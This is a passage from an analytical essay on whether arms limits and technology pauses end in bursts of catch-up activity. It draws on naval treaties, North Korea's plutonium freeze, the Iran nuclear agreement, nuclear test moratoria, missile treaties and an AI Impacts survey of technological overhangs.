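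Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the survey, looked for data on the total tonnage of different navies. The figures he found initially seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. He then consulted the person who writes Naval Gazing, who convinced him that the figures were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger doubted that any dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two. He also argued that a navy's tonnage depends mostly on the international situation.

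The American records support Heninger's suspicion about the data. The disputed figures put the American navy at 11.3 million tons in 1945, more than twice the authorised strength of its main combat types a year earlier. Much of the difference is probably auxiliaries and landing craft. Walsh reports that Congress authorised over 9 million tons of these between June 1940 and mid-1944, in addition to the combat ships. A series that includes them is a poor guide to the number of carriers or battleships. But Heninger was too pessimistic about the alternatives. Treaty allowances, authorisations and the dates of individual ships are accurate to much better than a factor of two, at least for the large ships that matter here.

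The records also confirm the commenter's point that the carrier fleet grew enormously, though his total was too high for the ships in service when Japan surrendered. The United States then had 28 fleet and light carriers and 71 escort carriers, or about 49 by his own weighting, nearly seven times the pre-war figure.

The order dates, however, are strong evidence against the treaties as the cause of this buildup. Only three of the 28 larger carriers (Saratoga, Ranger and Enterprise) dated from the treaty years, and the navy ordered the other 25 in July 1940 or later. The limits also did little to restrain American carrier building. Ten years after the Washington treaty, Lexington and Saratoga still filled only about half of the American allowance, and the navy used up the rest only when it laid down Wasp in 1936. If the limits had been holding back many carriers, the navy would have started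 building them in 1937, but it laid down only one, Hornet, in the four years after the limits ended.

Better aircraft are a more plausible kind of stored progress, because the treaties did not limit them. But the navy put new aircraft on its existing carriers as they became available, without waiting for the limits to end, so most of the improvement arrived gradually. The treaty years did give the navy experience in operating carriers, and Somogyi and Blanton credit the Yorktown and Enterprise, both laid down in 1934, with influencing later classes. Because of this experience, the navy knew what to spend the money on when Congress released huge sums in 1940.

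Naval Gazing's author made a similar point in the exchange. He argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that it built so many carriers because they had become useful and yards could build them fairly quickly. He doubted that it would have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945 with neither the treaties nor the war. The number of ships the United States built therefore depended on the war, though accumulated experience helped shape which types it chose. War also explains much of the speed of construction. The Essex was larger than the Yorktown but took half as long to build, mostly because the navy now had priority over civilian customers and money for new shipyards.

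### A comparison with forces that had no limit

British spending provides another test of Heninger's explanation. Treaties limited the British navy until the end of 1936 but did not limit the army or air force. If the end of the limits had released a large backlog, naval spending should have risen faster than spending on the other two services. *Early Replacement* gives annual spending on equipment and stores in millions of pounds.

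| Year ending in March | Army | Navy | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 |
| 1935 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 |
| 1936 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 |
| 1937 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| 1938 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| 1939 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 |

Over five years, naval spending on equipment quadrupled, while the army's rose almost tenfold and the air force's nearly twelvefold. Naval spending also grew the least in proportion in the two years after the limits ended. In the first full year without them, it rose by half, while the air force's rose by two-thirds and the army's doubled.

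The comparison is imperfect because the navy started from a higher level, so the same increase in pounds was a smaller percentage increase. The government also feared German bombing and gave the air force priority, which may have left the navy with less money than it could have used. Still, the figures suggest that Britain would have rearmed at sea in the late 1930s with or without an expiring treaty, since it was also rearming on land and in the air. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls the rise in total defence spending, from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent of national income in four years, the largest peacetime increase in British economic history.

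A backlog can also build up without a treaty, as it did in Britain's air force. In 1934 and 1935 British air planners were reluctant to buy large numbers of aircraft, because all-metal monoplanes with much better engines would soon make existing types obsolete. They waited for the new types and began ordering them on a large scale in 1936.

### The slow answer to Japan

A different criticism of the treaties is that they left compliant countries unprepared for one that did not comply. Costlow argues that hopes of further agreements discouraged Congress from paying for ships it might soon have to scrap, and made it hard for the British Admiralty even to ask for carriers that the treaty allowed. He cites the historian John Maurer's judgement that Britain and the United States blundered by trying to preserve the treaty system in the 1930s when they should have treated its collapse as a signal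 to rearm.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930 and became secretary of war in 1940, rejected this. In his memoir, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he blamed the missing ships on Congress and the president, who had public support, rather than on the treaty. The unused allowance supports him, since a government that wanted a stronger fleet could legally have built one. A weaker version of Costlow's argument is still plausible, because the treaties may have made it easier for politicians to do what they already preferred. The reluctance also lasted well after the limits ended. In March 1938 the economist John Maynard Keynes complained of a "paralysis of will" in Britain, as quoted in Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026).

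The American delay was dangerous, whatever its cause. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' public notice that it would leave the treaty, and by early 1938 its rivals knew it would not deny building oversized battleships. Yet the United States did not authorise a fleet on a comparable scale until July 1940, five and a half years after the notice, and few of those ships could be ready before 1943. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that American naval preparedness would surpass Japan's "after next autumn", leaving Japan to surrender without a fight. Costlow takes this as evidence that Japan attacked when it did partly because American rearmament had started late and was now moving fast.

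The commenter on the AI Impacts survey similarly argued that Japan would never have attacked if the United States had built carriers at a steadier rate. That is speculative, since Japan also had other pressing reasons to fight, including an American oil embargo. But the treaties would have allowed much of this building. At the end of 1933, the United States was 477,000 tons of modern ships below its treaty limits, and building them would have put it in a much stronger position to respond to Japan when the limits ended.

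## Inspectors' records: the limits on North Korea's and Iran's nuclear programmes

The negotiators who limited North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994 and Iran's in 2015 tried to improve on the naval treaties, which had no inspectors. Both agreements relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and the American side designed the Iran agreement to give other governments the time they would need to respond to a breach. The inspectors counted fuel rods, uranium and machines, so their records show what each country held while the limit applied, more precisely than anything historians have for the Soviet weapons laboratories in 1961.

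### Breakout time as a yardstick

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing enough of one of them is usually the hardest part. In nuclear policy, breakout time normally means how long a country would need to produce enough for one weapon, excluding the time needed to build the weapon itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence estimated in 2015 that building the weapon would take Iran about a year, though Iran could do that work while still producing the material.

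American negotiators used breakout time to decide what to ask of Iran. A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that the measure had helped them quantify their goals and had also been useful for "selling it politically". They aimed for a year, which Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on President Barack Obama's National Security Council, said was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response. The target was therefore a judgement about how long those countries would need, and some models of an AI pause also try to estimate this response window.

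The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) describes several weaknesses of breakout time as a measure. Estimates often assume the worst case, and analysts disagree about how well newer centrifuges work. Breakout time measures a country's capability but not its intent, and a single untested bomb would be of little use. The Congressional Research Service adds that the one-year estimate assumes Iran would use plants it had declared to inspectors, although the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

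### North Korea's stored fuel

Inspections in North Korea began in 1992, and the inspectors' analysis soon suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that might have settled the matter. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that prevented inspectors from working out what the reactor had produced earlier.

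The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze the reactor, the plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, a fuel factory and two much larger, unfinished reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange modern power reactors and fuel oil. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities only when the new reactors were nearly complete. The terms, summarised in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, also required North Korea to store the used fuel safely and "eventually ship" it abroad.

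North Korea had about 8,000 fuel rods at Yongbyon, with enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. Alvarez, the senior official in the first American delegation to visit the site, found most of them corroding in a pool of murky water (Alvarez 2003). American contractors and North Korean workers sealed the rods in steel containers by October 1997, at a cost of about $20 million, and IAEA inspectors monitored the site. This removed a serious safety hazard and made any theft of fuel easy to notice. It also left the whole stock in North Korea in a stable condition.

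*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013) confirms that North Korea complied with the freeze on plutonium. But American intelligence believed that the country had already separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons before 1992, and 17 rounds of talks with the IAEA brought no progress on checking this. North Korea had also begun a separate effort to enrich uranium, which Alvarez dates to about 1998. This effort was a substitute for what the agreement had stopped, like the large cruisers that navies built in the 1920s, but unlike them it was secret, and the United States considered it a violation.

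### The restart of 2002–03

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to the enrichment programme. KEDO, the international consortium in charge of the new reactors, then suspended the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze, and ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras. The IAEA (2002) reported that North Korea had also unsealed the pool holding the 8,000 rods. On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave. The monitoring exposed the breakout immediately, but no government stopped it.

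North Korean officials later said they had processed all the stored fuel between mid-January and the end of June 2003. An unofficial American delegation saw the empty pool in January 2004 but could not confirm the rest of the story. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2004) reports that the CIA had expected five or six additional weapons by mid-2003, so the claimed timetable was at least plausible. Other observers had doubted that North Korea could move so fast. Alvarez thought plants idle for eight years would need a long series of repairs and trials, and a senior American official suspected a bluff.

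Without the stored fuel, North Korea would have had to wait much longer. The small reactor produced roughly one weapon's worth of plutonium a year. Squassoni calculated that if it ran for three years after its restart, the new fuel would be ready for processing by August 2006 and would yield enough plutonium for two or three weapons. The stored fuel offered about twice as much plutonium three years sooner. The reactor had produced all of that plutonium by 1994, before the freeze, and the agreement had only postponed its use.

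North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, almost four years after the freeze ended. A country that has the material for a weapon still has to build one, and North Korea may also have had political reasons to wait.

A second limit ended more abruptly. In July 2007 inspectors confirmed that North Korea had again shut down its plants at Yongbyon, under an agreement that did not yet cover enrichment or existing weapons. The inspectors left on 16 April 2009, and North Korea tested its second device on 25 May, less than six weeks later. By then it had a stock of separated plutonium and experience from its first test, and the shutdown had removed neither.

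### What the freeze gained and what it left behind

The extra plutonium North Korea would have had without the freeze is a better measure of the Agreed Framework than breakout time. Breakout time is not much help because North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for a weapon when it signed.

In late 1994, North Korea had perhaps one or two weapons' worth of separated plutonium and another five or six in used fuel. At the reactor's usual estimated output, eight more years of operation would have added about eight, for a total of 14 to 16 by the end of 2002. The reactor had a poor record, and Alvarez saw some 700 damaged rods from its early years. But even if the reactor had produced only half the estimated output, the total would have been 10 to 12. At the end of the freeze, the total was still six to eight, of which only one or two weapons' worth was separated. In 2009, more than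 six years after the freeze ended, Niksch (2009), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*, estimated that the country had produced enough for five to eight.

The unfinished reactors matter even more. The CIA estimated that they could together have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, whereas Nikitin puts North Korea's total separated stock in 2013 at between 30 and 50 kilograms. North Korea would have needed years to complete them and might not have managed it. Still, the freeze did lasting damage to the country's capacity, much as the shortage of naval orders had done to British armour and gun makers. The American visitors of 2004 found the unfinished reactor at Yongbyon badly corroded, with cracks in its concrete and no cranes on the site.

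North Korea obtained several weapons' worth of plutonium in a few months, but still had much less than it probably would have had without a limit. The effect on uranium is harder to judge. In November 2002 the CIA thought that an enrichment plant might be ready by the middle of the decade and produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. North Korea didn't show American visitors a new plant until November 2010. If the freeze prompted the enrichment effort, the uranium produced later offsets some of the plutonium that the freeze prevented, but there are no inspectors' figures for that uranium.

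Critics of the agreement have a strong case against its design. It rewarded North Korea year after year but let it keep the fuel and left its past production unexplained, so the country could withdraw at any time with the material for several weapons. Defenders reply that the alternative in 1994 was either a growing plutonium stock or a war. Alvarez, who had worked on the agreement and strongly opposed abandoning it, argued that a restarted plutonium programme could supply about ten times as many weapons as the enrichment programme. On that view, the Bush administration gave up a working limit on plutonium, the greater danger, because of a violation involving enrichment.

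The estimates suggest that the freeze was worth having, as its defenders argue, at least until 2002. The critics are right that shipping the fuel out in the 1990s would have closed the fastest route to a bomb. But North Korea had agreed to give up the fuel only as the new power reactors were built, and workers did not pour concrete for the first one until August 2002. North Korea might well have refused a deal that took the fuel first.

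### The Iran agreement

Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend parts of its nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, but the suspension did not last. By 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under an interim deal that year, it stopped its most advanced enrichment and diluted or converted the uranium it had produced that way. Iran reached the full agreement with the United States and five other powers in 2015, and it took effect in January 2016.

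The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors. Iran shipped most of its remaining enriched uranium to Russia. The agreement let Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, and do some research on better models. Iran kept its engineers and much of its equipment, but lost the stock that would have let it break out quickly.

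American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, still put its breakout time at about 12 months.

| Date | Position of the limits | Estimated breakout time | Origin of the estimate |
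|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Before the agreement | 2 to 3 months | US officials |
| January 2019 | Iran complying, United States withdrawn | About 12 months | US director of national intelligence |
| June 2020 | Iran exceeding several limits | 3 to 6 months | Range given by the Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | Most limits exceeded | As little as 1 week | State Department |
| February 2023 | Most limits exceeded | About 12 days | Defense Department |
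| May 2025 | Most limits exceeded | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave Congress the 2023 figure and called Iran's progress since the withdrawal "remarkable", KEYT reported. It is slightly longer than the 2022 figure, but the officials may have used different assumptions, so the difference doesn't show that Iran had slowed down.

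### Six years of small steps

Iran moved past the limits gradually. In 2019 and 2020 it told the IAEA its plans in advance and let inspectors measure the results. The Arms Control Association concluded in 2020 that Iran wanted to pressure the other parties into restoring sanctions relief and was not rushing to build a bomb. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access, and they could no longer check its centrifuge workshops. The Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, but Iran rejected a draft deal in 2022, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*.

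Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew with each step. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kilograms enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent. In May 2022 its total enriched stock was 3,809 kilograms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2022). On 13 June 2025 it was 9,875 kilograms, more than 30 times the old cap. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that 441 kilograms of this were enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of those 441 kilograms.

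Iran produced this uranium after it began breaching the agreement, so the stock was not a backlog built up under the limits. The stored centrifuges and permitted research may have helped Iran expand, but most of the increase came from years of new production. Iran also had a partly new motive, since it was responding to the American withdrawal and to sanctions, which makes the case a clear example of extra effort caused by the way a limit ended.

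Knowledge was the only gain that Iran could not have given up. State Department officials thought its breakout time would rise if it returned to all the old limits, but would stay below a year because its engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* similarly warned that the one-year margin might become impossible to restore. Some of that learning could have begun under the permitted research, but officials attributed it to operating advanced centrifuges, which Iran did much more after 2019.

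From 2022 until the middle of 2025, Iran was nevertheless within about a week of having enough material for a weapon, but according to American intelligence it was not building one. A country can keep a very short breakout time for years, and governments that read the estimate as a forecast of when Iran would break out would have been wrong throughout that period.

### Was Iran's later position worse?

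Measured by breakout time, Iran was much closer to a weapon in 2025 than before the agreement, but it would have kept advancing without the limits too. After its first breaches, it needed less than three years to cut its breakout time from a year to about a week. Starting from two or three months in 2013, with twice as many centrifuges already running, it could probably have reached that point several years earlier. The limits seem to have delayed Iran's progress, but it made up for the delay after the agreement collapsed.

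This assumes other governments would have allowed it. Critics of the agreement could answer that without a deal, the sanctions would have continued and Iran might have conceded more or run short of money. They also objected that the one-year margin was guaranteed for only a decade. The limits would have started to expire in January 2026, and Iran could then have shortened its breakout time lawfully, with a stronger economy and its plants intact. That seems the best argument against the agreement, since it applies even if Iran never cheated.

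Defenders point out that the limits were working when the United States left. Iran had given up most of its stock, inspectors had unusual access, and there would have been seven more years to negotiate an extension. Nobody can know what Iran would have done when the limits expired. The record shows that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time while they held, and that it fell steeply only after the United States withdrew.

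Iran's route back was also slower than North Korea's. By its own account, North Korea needed less than six months to process fuel for five or six weapons, because the fuel was already in a pool next to the reactor. Iran had to make its material again. It might have done this in about a year if it had hurried, so its caution explains some of the difference. Even a year, though, would have given more warning than the Agreed Framework did.

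### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

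The attacks also ended the IAEA's measurements, because the agency withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them in November after the agency's board passed another resolution. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. When the agency's inspectors returned in June, they could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

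Iran's foreign minister has said that the uranium is under rubble and that there is no plan to recover it. In March 2026 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Inspectors can't check either statement. On 13 November the agency admitted, in a confidential report seen by Reuters, that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later four Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

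Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Western governments can reply that inspection duties still apply in wartime. But Najafi's complaint is partly fair, because Iran would be telling inspectors the location of material that two countries had just tried to bomb. Iran also refuses to send the uranium abroad. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has said it will not part with "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

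Current public estimates of Iran's breakout time are therefore not very reliable. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which should have lengthened the time. But it could still be short if the 441 kilograms of enriched uranium survived and Iran has a working enrichment plant that nobody has inspected. Before June 2025, inspectors could have told other governments within days that the uranium was being moved.

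North Korea's experience suggests that this knowledge is hard to recover. In 2003 the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned that even a renewed freeze might not restore the position of late 2002, because nobody could confirm what North Korea had done since the inspectors left. When North Korea declared its plutonium in 2008, it reportedly gave a figure of 37 kilograms, and outside estimates still ranged from 30 to 50. Negotiators of a new agreement with Iran would start with the same problem, because they could not set a reliable limit on a stock that nobody had counted since June 2025.

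## How often a burst follows a pause: other arms limits and other technologies

North Korea's freeze, the Iran agreement, the test moratorium of 1958 and the naval treaties are well known partly because they collapsed. Writers who want to warn about pauses naturally pick limits that ended badly, so their examples can't show how often pauses end in a burst. Suppose five halts agreed since 1900 had ended in one. The frequency would be 10 per cent if governments had agreed to fifty halts and 100 per cent if they had agreed to only five, but a writer looking for dramatic endings would find the same five cases either way.

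The remedy is to start from the limits and see what followed each one, even when little did. This is hard because few historians study limits that ended quietly, and a limit still in force provides little evidence either way, since a burst could still follow when it ends.

How often a burst follows a pause also depends on what counts as a pause. Britain carried out no nuclear tests from 1966 to 1973 and just one in 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's yearly counts. India tested once in 1974 and not again until May 1998, when it set off five devices within three days. Neither gap came from a declared moratorium. Including the British gap would make bursts look rarer, while including the Indian one would make them look more common.

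### Other limits on weapons

The table lists the main limits on nuclear testing since 1963 and two missile treaties that have ended since 2019. The American and Russian halts are measured from each country's last test.

| Limit | Length | How it ended | What could build up | Activity afterwards, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tests outside the ground, 1963 | 63 years | Still in force | Experiments that need the atmosphere or space | Testing continued underground, faster than before 1958 in the American case |
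| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | About 18 months | Moscow resumed because the United States had kept testing | Designs waiting for a test | Slightly faster for ten months, then slower |
| French test halt, 1992–95 | About 3 years 5 months | A new president ordered a final series | Designs, and data for computer simulation | Faster for five months, then no tests at all |
| Russian test halt | 36 years | Holding in October 2026 | Designs and better simulation | No restart |
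| American test halt | 34 years | Holding in October 2026 | Designs and better simulation | No restart |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1988–2019 | 31 years | American withdrawal | Similar missiles for ships and aircraft | A first test within weeks, but slow deployment |
| New START, 2011–26 | 15 years | Expiry | Stored warheads and unused space on missiles | Not yet clear |

### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

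The Soviet halt of 1985 is the best comparison with the moratorium of 1958, because the same country again stopped nuclear testing and later resumed it. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing in August 1985, but the United States did not follow. *Nuclear explosions*, a chapter by Fieldhouse and Norris in a 1987 yearbook on armaments, describes how he extended the halt four times while American tests continued. In April 1986, after a test in Nevada, the Soviet government declared itself free to resume, but a month later Gorbachev extended the halt again in a television speech about the Chernobyl accident. By December the newspaper Pravda had counted 24 American tests since the halt began, four of them unannounced. Moscow then said it would resume after the first American test of 1987, and it did in February.

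This halt did not end in a burst, which suggests that a backlog alone is not enough to produce one. Soviet designers had gone a year and a half without a test while their rivals learned from two dozen. In the last ten months of 1987, after testing resumed, the Soviet Union carried out 23 tests, a rate of about 27 a year. That was above its 1980 to 1984 average of 23 a year but matched the 27 tests it carried out in 1984. The pace then fell to 16 tests in 1988, seven in 1989 and one in 1990. From 1985 to 1988 the Soviet Union carried out 49 tests, 44 fewer than it would have at its earlier average.

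The earlier average is also a better baseline than the one for 1958, because the Soviet Union didn't rush to test before the halt. It carried out only ten tests in the preceding seven months. These counts could be off by one or two. The Soviet government reported nine explosions for 1985, more than seismologists had identified, and some Soviet explosions were for civilian engineering. But errors that small couldn't hide a series like the one in 1961.

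Several differences between the two halts may explain why there was no burst in 1987. The later halt was about half as long. All the tests were underground by then, so crews had to prepare a shaft or tunnel instead of loading a bomb onto an aircraft. An unratified treaty of 1974 also set a ceiling of 150 kilotons, which ruled out very large explosions. And Gorbachev still wanted a ban on testing, whereas Khrushchev had wanted to frighten the West over Berlin. This last difference fits the view that the Soviet surplus of 1961–62 came mostly from greater effort rather than from stored designs. But two episodes are too few to separate its effect from those of the other differences, and slow preparation alone might have spread out any backlog.

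### France's last tests

France stopped testing on 8 April 1992, when Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told the National Assembly that the president had suspended that year's tests in the Pacific (quoted in the French atomic energy agency's history of the programme, CEA 2026). President François Mitterrand renewed the halt several times. His successor, Jacques Chirac, ended it within weeks of taking office. On 13 June 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists' country guide to France, Chirac announced that France would carry out eight last tests between September and the following May and then sign a treaty banning all tests.

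The Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reports that Chirac's military advisers strongly recommended the series, and that it was meant to give scientists the data they needed to replace live tests with computer simulation. Some of this need presumably arose because the halt had interrupted their work. But Chirac also wanted to finish before the end of 1996 so that France could sign the treaty. The coming limit on testing was therefore part of the reason for the hurry, as it had been for all three nuclear powers in the autumn of 1958.

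Whether the French series counts as a burst depends on the period used to measure it. France carried out six tests in about five months, a rate of roughly 14 a year. That is nearly double its late-1980s pace of about eight a year, according to figures from NRDC, an American environmental group whose researchers compiled a databook on nuclear weapons. By calendar year, however, France carried out five tests in 1995, fewer than the six in 1991. The five-month rate also exaggerates the change if French crews normally did most of a year's tests within a few months.

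The total number of tests is less ambiguous. At its 1990 and 1991 rate, France would have carried out about 23 tests between April 1992 and January 1996. It carried out about 17 fewer, and it has not tested since. NRDC estimated that France had needed around 20 tests for each type of weapon, so eight would have been too few to develop a new type from scratch, though they could have finished one that was nearly ready.

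France ended the series early. The sixth of the eight planned tests, a 120-kiloton explosion on 27 January 1996, was the last, according to *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test* by the CTBTO, the body that monitors the global test ban. Protests had spread to boycotts of French goods. Analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain. A government that expects such a reaction has a reason to keep a restart short. The Soviet Union had little such reason in 1961, because it had already accepted the criticism and the United States soon resumed testing too.

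### Test limits that have held

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States averaged 46 tests a year from 1964 to 1969, up from 36 a year from 1955 to 1958, while the Soviet average stayed at about 16. The ban changed where they tested much more than how often. This matters for counting bursts because designers who could test underground had less reason to save up designs. When activity moves elsewhere, there is also less to catch up on if the limit ends.

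Sixty-three years later, none of the original three parties has returned to atmospheric testing. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere for some time. China's atmospheric test of 1980 may have been the last by any country, and its government announced in March 1986 that it would conduct no more. Of the 2,056 tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, 528 were in the atmosphere.

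The present halts cover all nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union last tested on 24 October 1990 and the United States on 23 September 1992. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991, and the United States followed a year later (Acronym Institute, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, 1998). Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962, so the American decision stopped its tests as well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, opened for signature in September 1996. It has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

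The moratorium came under more strain in October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests to match what he said other countries were doing. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms-control podcast, that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later remarks by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

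A week later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested. In September 2026 his foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (Zakharova, 2026), a state broadcaster's report by a different Zakharova.

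The halt was still holding on 9 October 2026, when Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said that no state was openly violating the treaty (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, including one at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020, but Kimball called the monitoring data on that event inconclusive. Inspectors could settle the question by visiting the site, but they can't demand a visit until the treaty enters into force. On 30 September, American crews set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert, which the National Nuclear Security Administration used to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

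These halts have lasted about twelve times as long as the one that ended in 1961, which shows that a long halt need not become harder to keep each year. We can't tell from them what a restart would look like. Stored capability could be large by now, since designers have had three decades of faster computers and no chance to test their newest ideas with an explosion. But the same computers have reduced the need to test. France, for example, set up its simulation programme in 1996 to vouch for its warheads without explosions.

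The halt has also left some countries with more to learn from new tests than others. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so a new round would probably teach Chinese designers more. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025), a Defense News article, expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up in knowledge. Kimball likewise predicts a chain reaction. That is plausible, because Pakistan carried out its first tests in May 1998, just over two weeks after India tested. Such a chain would produce a burst in the number of tests per year, but most of them would be reactions to the first country's test.

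### Missiles and warheads

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. A little over two weeks later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own. The treaty had never covered missiles fired from ships, so an existing type had remained available during the limit, and American engineers could launch it from land.

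Deployment was much slower. The US Army first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine that November. Without treaty declarations, outsiders can only estimate how many missiles each side has deployed since 2019, but the known deployments are small compared with the arsenals of the 1980s. Russia also allegedly violated the limit before it ended, so some of its build-up may have started early, as Italy's did in the naval case when it built oversized cruisers.

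New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. After the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

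New START is an unusually clear example of a limit that left capability in storage. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads but let it keep others in reserve, and many missiles could carry more warheads than they did. Either country could therefore exceed the limit by loading warheads it already owned, which is far quicker than building new missiles. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the treaty lapsed because Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Gatilov had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and Russia has reserve warheads too.

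It is too early to say whether New START's expiry has caused a burst. Neither side now has to report its deployed warheads or admit inspectors, so a modest increase could go unnoticed for some time. Less than a year has passed, which is also a short time for a military programme. The naval powers laid down several battleships within a year of their limits expiring in 1936, but the largest American increases came years later and for other reasons. If either country loads its reserve warheads quickly, New START will be a better example of an overhang than any of the nuclear test halts, because the reserves existed before the treaty expired and analysts had roughly estimated their size.

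### Heninger's survey of other technologies

There are few arms limits, so Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in technology generally. His 2023 survey for AI Impacts draws on two collections, which together contain several hundred graphs. The Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in progress has 21 case studies, most of which give only record performances.

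Heninger first looked for cases where progress followed a trend, paused, and then rapidly returned to the trend. He then checked what had caused each pause and recovery. Separately, he tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

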